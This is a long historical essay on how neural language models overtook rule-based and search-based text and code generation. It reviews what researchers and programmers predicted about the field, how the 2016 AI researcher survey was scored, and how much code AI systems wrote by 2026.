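# Why experienced programmers and language researchers underestimated neural text and code generation

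## How computers wrote text and code before large language models

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds computer systems to analyse, translate or produce human language. Program synthesis is the field that builds programs automatically from specifications, examples or descriptions. For most of the 2010s the two fields were largely separate, and both produced narrow systems. For example, a text generator might produce only weather reports, and a program synthesiser might assemble only short programs of one kind. By the end of 2022 a single kind of system, the large language model, could write both essays on request and working code in ordinary programming languages.

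Many people who built or studied text and code generators by hand did not anticipate the success of neural ones. Quanta Magazine interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers for an oral history of the period, and several recalled dismissing the crucial invention behind them when it appeared. Their expectations came from the tools they knew, which worked quite differently.

### Predicting the next word

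A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next word or symbol in a text. *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2026), uses the unfinished sentence "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully" as an example. Most readers would expect "blue" or "clear" to follow, and hardly anyone would expect "refrigerator". A language model represents such expectations as numbers by giving every word in its vocabulary a probability, and the probabilities add up to one.

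To write text with such a model, the computer draws a word at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text, recalculates the probabilities for the longer text and draws again. The hard part is getting good probabilities. The procedure itself dates from around 1950, and large language models still generate text in essentially this way.

The obvious way to predict the next word is to search a huge collection of text for the Walden Pond phrase and count how often "blue" comes next. But people constantly produce new sentences, and even the whole web contains too few copies of most long phrases for useful counts. An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and an n-gram model avoids this problem by ignoring nearly all of the context. A bigram model uses only the last word, so it counts how often "blue" follows "beautifully". A trigram model uses the last two words.

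Jurafsky and Martin calculate word probabilities from the 9,332 recorded sentences of an old dialogue system that answered questions about restaurants in Berkeley. The word "I" occurs 2,533 times and is followed by "want" 827 times, so the probability of "want" after "I" is 827/2,533, or about 0.33. Multiplying such probabilities along a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence, which is about 0.000031 for "I want English food". A trigram model, which applies this kind of counting to runs of three words, was built from Jane Austen's novels and generated "cried he, with a smile of associating and now and then I bowed". The output is nonsense as a whole, although each run of three words is plausible.

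Recurrent neural networks removed the fixed window. A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn an input into an output. A recurrent network takes in one word at a time and carries along a list of numbers, the hidden state, as a running memory. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *RNNs and LSTMs*, give the update rule:

$$h_t = g(Uh_{t-1} + We_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is a list of numbers representing the current word, $h_{t-1}$ is the memory from the previous step, $U$ and $W$ are tables of weights, and $g$ is a fixed non-linear function. Another table of weights converts the new memory $h_t$ into probabilities for the next word. In training, the computer compares those probabilities with the word that came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the next word.

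A recurrent network's hidden state can in principle hold information from the first word, but in practice it mostly reflects recent ones. In the sentence "The flights the airline was canceling were full," the network must keep the plural "flights" in memory past the singular "airline" to give "were" a high probability. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, eased this problem with learned gates that control what the memory drops, adds and passes on.

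By the middle of the decade these networks had clearly overtaken models based on counting word sequences. Language models are usually compared by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among on average, so lower is better. Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013), in *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*, reported 67.6 for a standard 5-gram model and got their best results with a recurrent network. On the same test, Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, lowered the best score for a single model from 51.3 to 30.0. Karpathy (2015), in the blog post *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, showed networks that wrote text one character at a time and released the code.

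### Writing by rule

Businesses that needed reliable text mostly used rule-based generation, in which people write the rules for what to say and how to phrase it. The input is usually data, such as a table of temperatures or the statistics of a football match. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (Gatt and Krahmer, 2017) defined the field as producing text or speech from non-linguistic input, which is much narrower than writing whatever a user asks for.

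The simplest way for a program to write text is to fill gaps in a template. On 17 March 2014, the Los Angeles Times was the first newspaper to report a small earthquake near Beverly Hills, within three minutes, because a program had inserted the incoming readings into a prepared text.

More elaborate systems chose their content, ordered it and then phrased it. Reiter, in *Building Natural Language Generation Systems*, found versions of these steps in almost every applied system of the 1990s. Nearly three decades later Reiter (2024), in *Natural Language Generation*, described them in a forecast generator that the company Arria built for the UK's Met Office in 2014. One of its forecasts, for Heathrow airport, contains the words "Staying dry, but becoming cloudier from early evening". Getting there from a table of numbers went roughly like this:

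1. The program finds a pattern in the data: the chance of rain stays below 5% throughout.
2. It turns the pattern into something a reader would care about, namely that the day will be dry.
3. It selects and orders the points, and marks the contrast between dry weather and growing cloud, which will become the word "but".
4. It picks a suitable phrase for each point, here "staying dry".
5. It settles the grammar, down to the capital S at the start of the sentence.

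Rule-based systems gave developers control, because they could test a system and know that it would never produce something bizarre. Such a system also scaled well within its subject. Arria aimed to produce forecasts for 5,000 places, far more than human forecasters could write. But someone had to write and debug every rule, and much of that work could not be reused in the next application. Gatt and Krahmer observed that researchers could share methods for the late steps, such as grammar, between applications, while the early choices about content depended closely on the application.

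### Assembling a program by search

Program synthesis had its own version of the narrow system. A good specimen is DeepCoder, which Balog, Gaunt and colleagues (2016), in *DeepCoder*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2017. Its user supplies no description in words, only examples of inputs with the outputs they should give. One of the examples starts from this list:

−17, −3, 4, 11, 0, −5, −9, 13, 6, 6, −8, 11

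and should end with this one:

−12, −20, −32, −36, −68

A person studying the second list will eventually notice that the numbers are all negative, all multiples of four and in descending order. The program that produced it keeps the negative numbers, multiplies each by four, sorts them and reverses the order.

DeepCoder finds such programs in two stages. First, a neural network takes five input-output examples and estimates how likely the hidden program is to use each of 34 functions. For the lists above, sorting and multiplying by four should get high probabilities. Then a conventional search tries combinations of functions and checks each candidate program against the examples. The most effective version of the search starts with only the most probable functions and adds the next most probable ones whenever it fails.

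The gain comes from searching with fewer functions. One of the paper's proofs assumes that the time to search for a program of T steps grows as C^T, where C is the number of functions considered. Under that assumption, searching for a five-step program takes about 45 million units of work with all 34 functions and 100,000 with the ten most likely ones. In tests on three-step programs, plain enumeration needed a time limit of 861 milliseconds to solve 60% of the tasks, and the network's guidance cut this to 27 milliseconds.

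All this depended on a small special-purpose language. A DeepCoder program is a straight sequence of function calls on whole numbers and lists, and programmers can't write their own loops. General-purpose languages such as C++ allow so many more programs that most researchers avoided them. Even with its small language, DeepCoder could solve only the simplest problems on programming-competition websites.

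Balog and colleagues also tried having a recurrent network write the program directly, symbol by symbol. On three-step programs, the network took 292 seconds to solve a fifth of the tasks, while guided search took 1.3 milliseconds. They did not rule out that a more sophisticated network might do better.

### The transformer and pretraining

The network that did better came out of machine translation. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the running memory altogether. In their design, the transformer, every word draws directly on other words through an operation called attention:

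$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

For each word, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the word's query with the key of every word to score how relevant each one is. It divides the scores by the square root of $d_k$, the length of a key, and uses the softmax function to convert them into weights that add up to one. It then blends the values in those proportions to produce a new representation of the word that reflects its context. A transformer repeats this over several layers. When it generates text, a mask hides later words so that each prediction uses only the words before it.

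In the sentence about the airline, "flights" is one step away from the gap where "were" belongs, however many words separate them. Transformers were also faster to train, because a recurrent network cannot process the tenth word until it has finished the ninth, whereas a transformer can process all the words of a training text at once. This suits the parallel hardware used to train neural networks, although the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. The largest model in the paper trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors and beat earlier translation systems with a small fraction of the computation used to train them.

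Pretraining changed what people trained the networks on. Researchers had usually built a summariser by training a model on collected summaries, then started over with other data to build a translator. Pretraining adds a general first stage, in which the model learns to predict text in a large mixed collection. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word in 8 million web pages. When prompted in the right way, it could answer questions, summarise and translate to some degree, although specialised systems remained far ahead on those tasks. OpenAI's explanation was that such a varied collection already contains demonstrations of many tasks.

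The same method worked for code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) further trained OpenAI's GPT models on 159 gigabytes of code from the code-sharing site GitHub, written in Python, a general-purpose programming language. Codex, the resulting model, took a short description in English and wrote the function symbol by symbol, without a special-purpose language or a list of 34 permitted operations. One test problem asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions of a list, and Codex had a 17% chance of solving it in a single attempt. Starting from a model that had already learned English made training faster but, surprisingly, did not improve the final result, perhaps because there was so much code to learn from.

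That problem comes from HumanEval, a benchmark, or fixed set of test problems that researchers use to compare systems. Chen and colleagues wrote its 164 programming tasks by hand and used automatic tests to check the solutions. Codex solved 28.8% of the tasks with one attempt at each, and GPT-3, its more general predecessor, solved none.

The main events ran as follows.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
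| June 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer paper |
| October 2018 | Google introduces BERT, a pretrained transformer that soon breaks records on many language tasks |
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 |
| June 2020 | OpenAI releases GPT-3, more than 100 times as large as GPT-2 |
| July 2021 | OpenAI researchers publish the Codex paper; a version of Codex powers GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code to programmers |
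| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |

### Whose judgment

At least five groups had some professional basis for an opinion on how computer-generated text and code would develop. They knew different things, so "experts" is too loose a word for them.

Working programmers knew what software work involves, but most had never done research in natural language processing (NLP) or program synthesis. Academic NLP researchers knew the language tasks in detail, often because they had spent years on one of them. Program-synthesis researchers knew how quickly the number of possible programs grows with length. Singh and Kohli (2017), in *AP*, called automatic programming "the holy grail of Computer Science" and attributed the slow progress on larger programs mostly to the difficulty of search. Machine-learning researchers as a whole were a much larger group, and many of them worked on images,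 speech or robots and did not follow language research closely.

The staff of the laboratories that trained the largest models saw results before anyone else did. Sam Bowman, who was a professor at New York University before joining the AI company Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that the industry researchers doing the early work on scaling had never been closely engaged with academic natural language processing, whose researchers saw them as outsiders.

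These groups overlapped. Most of the DeepCoder team worked at Microsoft, so an industry job did not by itself put someone in the last group. Łukasz Kaiser co-wrote the transformer paper at Google and the Codex paper at OpenAI.

A forecaster's calibration is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about seven in ten of the events they give a 70% chance will happen. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, so an 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and a worse 0.64 if it does not.

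## What practitioners predicted, and when

Only some of what practitioners said about machine writing and programming before 2022 was prediction. A dated forecast names an event and a deadline, for example that machines will write most code by 2040, so anyone can check it later. "Decades away" is vaguer, but someone who said it in 2020 presumably did not expect the event before about 2040. "Today's systems can't do this" describes only the present. If it was true in 2016, later progress did not make it false, though people often remember it as a forecast.

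If a forecaster expects an event by 2040 and it happens in 2026, the forecast was correct, if rather cautious. Fast progress can disprove only a claim that something will not happen before a given date. Claims of that kind that name a year are surprisingly hard to find.

### Language researchers and deep learning

By 2015 deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, had sharply cut error rates in speech and image recognition, and its leading figures had begun to talk about language. In *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning*, Manning (2015) collected their remarks and answered them on behalf of worried computational linguists. At a workshop that summer, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence had compared natural language processing to a rabbit frozen in the path of deep learning, "waiting to be flattened". Yann LeCun, the director of Facebook's AI laboratory, had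 called language understanding the next big step for deep learning, but neither he nor Lawrence gave a date.

In November 2014 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, said he would be disappointed if in five years there was no system that could watch a YouTube video and "tell a story about what happened". If that counts as a forecast, it was too early. By November 2019 researchers could produce captions for short clips, but programs that could recount almost any video came several years later.

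Manning advised the field, "Don't panic". Deep learning had so far brought only modest gains on the harder language tasks, and he wrote, "It could easily turn out that this remains the case." He suggested that dramatic improvements might be possible only for signals such as sound and images. He hedged this guess and gave no date for it. It looked poor from late 2018, when BERT began breaking records across many language tasks.

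But Manning was more open to the winning method than some machine-learning researchers were. Michael Jordan, one of the most prominent of them, had said in September 2014 that he was much less convinced for language than for vision that the way forward was "to couple huge amounts of data with black-box learning architectures", which is a fair description of GPT-2. Manning wrote that he did not find this argument very convincing. Jordan was interested in language, though, and said that if he had a billion dollars for research, he would spend it on a NASA-sized NLP programme.

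Manning predicted that people who understood language would design the systems, because the "domain problems will not go away". He also quoted Joseph Reisinger's view that "generic machine learning" was a "pretty ridiculous idea" for a start-up. Five years later OpenAI was preparing to sell access to GPT-3, a single general model that customers could steer towards a task with a few examples.

Hornstein (2015), in *Never thought I would say this*, replied to Manning from the tradition of Noam Chomsky, which holds that people are born with specific knowledge of how languages work. Hornstein predicted that the limits of "brute force" deep learning would become obvious once its leaders turned to language. Unless they built the structural constraints of language into their systems, he expected them to keep ignoring the hard part, restricting themselves to a manageable domain, or promising a solution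 in five years.

Hornstein was right to distrust Hinton's five-year forecast, but his own main claim failed as a prediction about engineering. Nobody wrote rules of grammar into the transformer, and GPT-2 learned its English from web pages. Hornstein had partly hedged in a footnote, admitting he was far less sure what engineers needed from linguistics than what scientists studying the human mind needed. A reader who commented on the post predicted better, finding it hard to imagine that a system with insights from Chomskyan grammar built in would outperform a "massive 'dumb' deep neural network".

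Programmers who built text generators as a hobby could see the problems with statistical methods in their programs' output. One of them, Tariq Ali, predicted in 2016 that such methods would only ever be one part of a "toolkit". He thought they were good at evocative phrases but soon produced gibberish, so a program that wrote novels would also need hand-coded structure. After OpenAI announced GPT-3 on 28 May 2020, Ali withdrew the prediction in *Statistical Approaches Are Actually Pretty Good*. He still considered his description accurate for 2016, but wrote that his error was "assuming that it would always be true".

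Ali changed his mind in stages. GPT-2 left him "flabbergasted" in February 2019, and he wrote then that OpenAI's success made further improvement inevitable. But that improvement could still have been years away, so a programmer who wanted results that year had good reason to write the structure by hand. Only after GPT-3 was he persuaded that people should have waited. He then predicted that within 10 to 20 years a successor to GPT-3 would write novel-length works by itself. As a self-described pessimist, he leaned towards 20.

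### The 2017 quarrel over neural text

In June 2017, the month the transformer paper appeared, NLP researchers argued publicly about text generation. The argument began with Yoav Goldberg's harsh review of a paper on generating language with adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce text that another cannot distinguish from real text. Reiter (2017), in *Response to Goldberg's Blog on Deep Learning for NLG*, added a complaint from the rule-based side, recalling being "absolutely horrified" by a talk on neural generation at a leading NLP conference the year before.

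The speaker's team had judged its system only by BLEU, an automatic score that rewards overlap with reference texts. One of its main training sets consisted of text from a rule-based generator, so the network was learning to imitate the older technology. The speaker seemed unaware of earlier research on the same problems. Reiter thought the results looked considerably worse than what his own colleagues were producing 15 years earlier.

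All of this concerned existing papers. Reiter made no prediction, and he wrote that better experiments could convince him. He also asked how to measure the quality of a neural system's worst output as well as its average output, a reasonable question to ask before using such a system to write weather forecasts.

In the blog post *A Computational Linguistic Farce* (2017), a researcher who had spent years on word-counting methods conceded that their defeat by neural networks, first in language modelling and then in translation, was "a rout". The researcher doubted that neural networks would advance much further, because very few other language tasks had such large training sets. Where researchers had only test data, deep learning did "not have yet a superior answer". The shortage of training data was a real obstacle in 2017, but pretraining on ordinary text, which was plentiful, later got round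 it.

In the 2018 blog post *LeCun*, a language researcher noted an apparent change of heart in Yann LeCun about language and thought the NLP community had "begun to brush off the deep learning hype". Google introduced the neural language model BERT that October.

Four years after the quarrel, Reiter was still unimpressed, but now for the narrower reason that neural systems made too many factual errors. *Why neural language models don't work well in NLG* (Reiter, 2021) described a study of basketball reports that neural systems had written from match data. The average story contained 20 factual errors, many of them hard to notice, such as giving a player 8 points instead of 12. Arria, the company Reiter was writing for, would not consider the technology until that number fell at least a hundredfold, to no more than one error in every five stories.

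The post appeared in September 2021, 14 months before ChatGPT, and its title has aged badly, though its content has aged better. Reiter was discussing reports written from data for people who make decisions with them, and he acknowledged that neural models had succeeded in translation. Arria sold rule-based systems, so he had a commercial reason to stress the errors, but he also stated in numbers what would change the company's mind, which few other sceptics did. He did not say when those numbers would be reached.

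### The Winograd panel

One practitioner made a "not before" prediction, with a date, about Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that a reader can resolve only by knowing something about the world. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the word "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" means the suitcase. A program that guesses between the two candidates will score about 50%.

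Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the risks of advanced AI, was in the audience for a panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom had been agreeing that human-level AI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two panellists replied, rather tentatively, naming a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any, and high scores on Winograd schemas. Recent systems had scored 50 to 60% on the schemas, and one of them felt quite confident that nobody would reach 80 or 90% in two years, "regardless of the techniques people use".

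Yudkowsky told the story later in 2017 without naming the conference or the speaker. The best candidate is a meeting held that January by the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from technology. The institute's *BAI 2017* (2017) lists a panel on human-level AI on 7 January, and Yudkowsky spoke at the same meeting. When he told the story, he said the speaker had about a year left, so the deadline was probably January 2019.

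The claim held, although Yudkowsky had said that a new result of up to 70% gave the speaker reason to be nervous. Researchers did not all use the same schemas, however. On the usual set of 273, OpenAI reported a record 70.7% for GPT-2 in February 2019, just after the deadline. By the end of that year, other systems had reached about 90%.

The speaker picked a task and a short horizon, and was right. The example suggests that a correct two-year forecast is a poor guide to the third year. Yudkowsky cared more about the panellists' silence. He thought people who were sure about the coming decades should already have had a list of things that would be impossible within two years, but the panellists clearly had to start thinking about it when he asked.

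### Programs that write programs

Forrester's *Developers*, a blog post of December 2016, was the programmers' counterpart to Manning's article and even used the same words. In it, an analyst at the research company Forrester considered a system that could turn a business requirement in ordinary language into code, and wrote, "Don't panic! This is still science fiction". The analyst had surveyed more than 25 software vendors and consultancies, which mostly wanted AI for testing. The analyst expected AI to make developers more productive in the short term, and thought the speed of progress would depend on some of the harder problems, such as "unsupervised deep learning", in which a network learns from unlabelled data.

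The analyst chose a good problem but gave no date. Pretraining is learning of this kind, and less than five years later Codex was writing short functions. A function is much smaller than a business requirement, but code generation was no longer science fiction.

In 2017, Jay Jay Billings and colleagues, who worked in scientific computing, forecast that machines would write most of their own code by 2040, as machine learning, language processing and code generation improved together. They thought hardware might force the change, because computers would combine more and more kinds of processor and people would find it too hard to program them all efficiently by hand.

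A survey for the US Army shows where well-informed people expected progress to come from. Loaiza, Wheeler and Birdwell (2019), in *A Partial Survey on AI Technologies Applicable to Automated Source Code Generation*, reviewed the research for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the US government. In September 2019 they judged that generating code with AI was "not a solved problem" and that anyone who needed industrial-scale software should use conventional methods in almost all cases. Nobody could reasonably have disagreed. They then recommended six lines of research for funding:

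- inferring small programs from examples of inputs and outputs, as DeepCoder did
- translating English into code by way of a syntax tree, a diagram of a program's grammatical structure
- generating patches for faulty programs, which a system at MIT could already do for programs of up to a million lines
- converting written requirements into standard design diagrams and then into skeleton code
- turning sketches or screenshots of a user interface into code
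- representing programs by their structure in general, instead of generating them directly as text

The survey's funding recommendation was a poor forecast. Codex translated English into Python, as Loaiza and his co-authors had hoped a system would, but it did so by writing plain text one symbol at a time. They did cover a distant relative of Codex, a recurrent network that produced code character by character, but saw only narrow uses for it, such as supplying test data for compilers. People need programs that do something in particular, they argued, and the network's code was more or less random. The objection was sound for that network, because it took no instructions.

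Loaiza and colleagues were more accurate about code completion, where a tool suggests the next fragment while a programmer types. They called it promising because the fragments are small and the programmer can reject the bad ones, but they did not list it separately among the six. Two years later, GitHub Copilot did this. The researchers had warned that it is very difficult to tell in advance which approach will succeed.

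The clearest underestimate came from researchers who were building such systems. In Communications of the ACM's *Your Wish Is My CMD*, the journalist Neil Savage described a future in which software engineers, instead of writing code, would tell a computer what a program should do and it would write the program, perhaps stopping to ask questions. Chris Jermaine of Rice University and other computer scientists told Savage that this was decades away. Justin Gottschlich, who led research on the subject at Intel, thought full automation could take decades and called it "an outrageous goal".

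Swarat Chaudhuri told Savage that neural networks were "definitely not able to do tasks like programming end to end". He and Jermaine had good reason to think so, because the system they had developed together, PlinyCompute, could not write more than 50 or 60 lines of code.

The bibliographic site researchr lists Savage's article in issue 7 of the magazine's 2020 volume, the July issue, so readers got it about a month after GPT-3 was announced. The interviews were probably older, given how long magazines take to print. But GPT-2 had been public for more than a year, and Savage mentions neither model in the article.

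In the same article, Marc Brockschmidt, who co-created DeepCoder, said he did not expect any system to turn the request "write an operating system" into something like Windows 10, "no matter how far we get in research". The request leaves out nearly everything that matters about the result, so even a perfect programmer would have to guess. Better models can ask questions and guess sensibly, but progress in AI does not refute Brockschmidt's point, which is about the request rather than the system's ability.

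GPT-3 did not settle the matter for programmers either. Stack Overflow's *Neural networks could help computers code themselves*, written by a programmer and published in September 2020, disagreed with researchers who thought that people could leave the coding process entirely within a few years. "We are going to need human coders for a long while yet," the programmer wrote. The programmer knew that GPT-3 could write simple pieces of code from a description, but it could not yet study a design brief and work out the best approach. The programmer also believed that neural networks would never replace people because they could not create new solutions. The quoted sentence is a forecast about jobs, while the point about the design brief describes what software could do in 2020, so one could easily hold up even if the other did not.

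### How much code AI writes in 2026

Anthropic stated in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026 (Infobae, October 2026, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*). The company's engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. This is nearly the arrangement Jermaine described to Savage, and it took about six years instead of decades.

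The share of code written by machines can overstate how much human programming they have replaced. Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. People ask for much more code when it takes so little effort to produce, and some of it will be code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. The share also describes only one leading AI laboratory, so it cannot establish that machines write most of the world's code. Billings and colleagues forecast that for 2040, which now looks late.

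*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how Claude moved Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another in 11 days under the supervision of one engineer. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, roughly 9,000 times the length at which PlinyCompute failed.

GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of Rust, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026). One engineer led most of the project, with support from a team. The AI cost about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and the engineer estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

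Both projects were rewrites, so they do not settle Brockschmidt's objection. The engineers did not have to spell out what the new program should do, because the old one already showed it in complete detail. Building a new product from a one-sentence request is still a different problem. But Chaudhuri doubted that models could be precise enough to turn the rough shape of a program into code that runs, and half a million lines of working code are strong evidence that they can.

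### The statements in date order

| Date | Speaker | Role | Claim | Stated deadline | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2014 | Michael Jordan | Machine-learning researcher | Less convinced for language than for vision that huge data and black-box learning are the way to go | None | That method won |
| November 2014 | Geoffrey Hinton | Deep-learning researcher | "Disappointed" if no system can watch a video and tell its story | November 2019 | Too early by several years |
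| June 2015 | Yann LeCun | Head of Facebook's AI laboratory | Language understanding is the "next big step" | None | Right about the direction |
| July 2015 | Neil Lawrence | Machine-learning researcher | NLP is "waiting to be flattened" | None | Neural methods took over the field |
| 2015 | Manning | NLP researcher | Gains on harder language tasks could easily stay modest | None | Large gains from 2018 |
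| November 2015 | Hornstein | Linguist | Deep learning will stall on language unless it includes linguistic structure | None | Wrong as engineering |
| 2016 | Ali | Programmer | Statistical methods will be part of a "toolkit" | None | Withdrawn by Ali in 2020 |
| December 2016 | Forrester | Industry analyst | Code from plain-language requirements is "still science fiction" | None | True then; short functions by 2021 |
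| January 2017 (probably) | Unnamed panellist | AI researcher | No score of 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas | January 2019 | Correct; about 90% by the end of 2019 |
| June 2017 | *A Computational Linguistic Farce* | NLP researcher | No superior neural answer "yet" where training data is missing | None | True then; pretraining got round it |
| 2017 | Reiter | Researcher in rule-based generation | Neural papers have weak tests and poor output | None | Not a forecast |
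| 2017 | Billings and colleagues | Scientific-computing researchers | Machines will write most of their own code | 2040 | Already so at Anthropic |
| September 2019 | Loaiza and colleagues | Defence analysts | Code generation is "not a solved problem"; six lines deserve funding | None | True then; a different line won |
| July 2020 | Chris Jermaine and others, in Communications of the ACM | Program-synthesis researchers | Engineers who no longer write code are decades away | "Decades" | Largely so at Anthropic after six years |
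| 2020 | Ali | Programmer | A successor to GPT-3 will write novel-length works by itself | 2030 to 2040 | Not yet due |
| September 2020 | Stack Overflow | Programmer | Human coders needed "for a long while yet" | None | Engineers still direct and review in 2026 |
| September 2021 | Reiter | Researcher in rule-based generation | Errors must fall at least a hundredfold before Arria would consider neural models | None | A threshold, not a forecast |

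Few of these people made a prediction that rapid progress in AI could prove wrong. The panellist made one, named a year, and was right. Jermaine and his colleagues gave a timescale of "decades" and were wrong by a wide margin. Hornstein and Ali implied such a prediction but gave no date. Most of the other sceptics were describing systems that were as bad as they said.

### Why remembered quotations mislead

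These statements are not a representative sample, so they can't be used to estimate what share of practitioners were wrong. Ali's 2016 prediction is easy to find because he wrote a whole post about being wrong. Yudkowsky told the panel story to argue that experts cannot see big advances coming. Manning chose striking remarks by deep-learning enthusiasts because he wanted to answer them, and Savage went to specialists in program synthesis, who were heavily committed to other methods.

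Selective quotation can greatly exaggerate how many researchers were wrong. Suppose 1,000 researchers make predictions and 100 turn out to be badly wrong. If people later repeat half of the bad predictions but only 2% of the good ones, they will repeat 50 bad predictions and 18 good ones. Someone who knows only those quotations will think that nearly three-quarters of the researchers were wrong, when only a tenth were.

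The bias can also work in the other direction. People may forget over-optimistic forecasts faster, because a missed deadline like Hinton's is less amusing than a sceptic proved wrong. The reader who bet on the "dumb" network in 2015 did so in a comment under someone else's blog post, where almost nobody would look for it. Ordinary programmers, the largest group, hardly appear at all. Only Ali and the Stack Overflow author were writing as ordinary programmers, and two people are far too few to show what programmers in general believed. Finding out how common an opinion was requires asking a large group the same question in advance and keeping all the answers.

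## What surveys of AI researchers forecast in 2016 and after

In May and June 2016, a year before the transformer paper, Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts and four co-authors surveyed AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that they contacted 1,634 people who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and that 352 of them (21%) answered.

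A low response rate can bias a survey if people with strong views are more likely to reply. For this reason, the team left the subject out of its invitation and later compared respondents with a sample of non-respondents. Respondents had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for non-respondents, and the team considered differences like this small.

### The milestones and their dates

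Grace and her co-authors drew up 32 milestones and asked each respondent when four of them, chosen at random, would be "feasible". Feasible meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build such a system in less than a year if it chose to. Half the respondents gave the number of years until each milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that each would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

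For the Python milestone, a system had to write concise, efficient, readable code for a simple procedure such as quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list. It would get only a definition of a sorted list and several examples of quicksort sorting lists. The essay had to earn high grades in a high-school history class and pass plagiarism detectors. For most kinds of text and most popular languages, the translation had to match the work of someone fluent in both languages but unskilled at translating.

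AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* lists the median answers from respondents who gave dates for AI milestones in language, code and songs.

| Milestone | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer easily googled factual questions better than an expert | 2019 | 2021 | 2026 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2018 | 2023 | 2031 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2019 | 2023 | 2031 |
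| Write simple Python programs | 2019 | 2026 | 2036 |
| Answer easily googled open-ended questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026 | 2031 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2020 | 2026 | 2033 |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2021 | 2026 | 2036 |
| Write fiction good enough for the New York Times best-seller list | 2026 | 2046 | 2066 |

The median researcher expected only the last of these to take decades, and thought AI was as likely as not to write simple Python programs within ten years. Codex was writing them after five. The median forecast underestimated progress, but by far less than Chris Jermaine and the other program-synthesis specialists did in 2020, though they were considering a harder task.

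Each median comes from a small group of people who disagreed widely. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the answers and shows that just 17 people named years for the Python milestone, with 50% dates ranging from one to 25 years away. For the bestseller, 15 people gave dates ranging from ten to 90 years away.

### Levermore's score after six and a half years

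In February 2023 Patrick Levermore of the research group Rethink Priorities checked all 32 milestones and judged that AI systems had met ten (Levermore 2023). The researchers had expected about nine by then. He scored only the forecasts from the half who had named years, because the other half's first deadline was still three years away. He also allowed a year for a laboratory to build a feasible system, so he used the probabilities for 5.5 years after the survey instead of 6.5.

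The Brier score came to 0.21, which is easy to reproduce by hand. Take the Python milestone, which had a 10% chance by year 3 and a 50% chance by year 10. Levermore rounded down to the last probability reached, so at 5.5 years the forecast counted as 10%. He judged the milestone met, which makes the outcome 1:

$$(0.10-1)^2=0.81$$

For the bestselling novel he rounded up to 10%. No system had written one, so the outcome was 0 and the squared gap only 0.01. Six milestones that he judged met stood at 10%, and each costs 0.81. Seven stood at 50%, and each costs 0.25 whatever happened. The other 19 cost 0.01 each. The average is:

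$$\frac{6\times0.81+7\times0.25+19\times0.01}{32}=\frac{6.80}{32}\approx0.21$$

Levermore's rounding, which he worried was unfair to the researchers, hardly affects the score. Drawing straight lines between the survey's points and reading off the probabilities at 5.5 years gives a score of 0.22.

The six large mistakes account for about 70% of the total. Five were forecasts about tasks that involve language or code: writing Python, answering open-ended questions, answering questions with no definite answer, transcribing speech, and explaining a program's moves in a computer game. The sixth was about producing video of a scene from a new angle.

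Levermore also tested how the score would change if every forecast were later or earlier. It would have worsened to 0.26 if the researchers had expected each milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 if they had expected it 1.5 times sooner. Shifting the forecasts by a factor of 1.2 in either direction also worsened the score, so the researchers had the overall pace about right.

The researchers were much worse at predicting which tasks would come first. A forecaster who gave all 32 milestones the same 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, although nobody in 2016 could have known to pick 31%. Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the milestones once and got 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would move fastest. An average shuffle would score about 0.27, so the evidence is weaker than his single shuffle suggests, but it still supports his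 conclusion.

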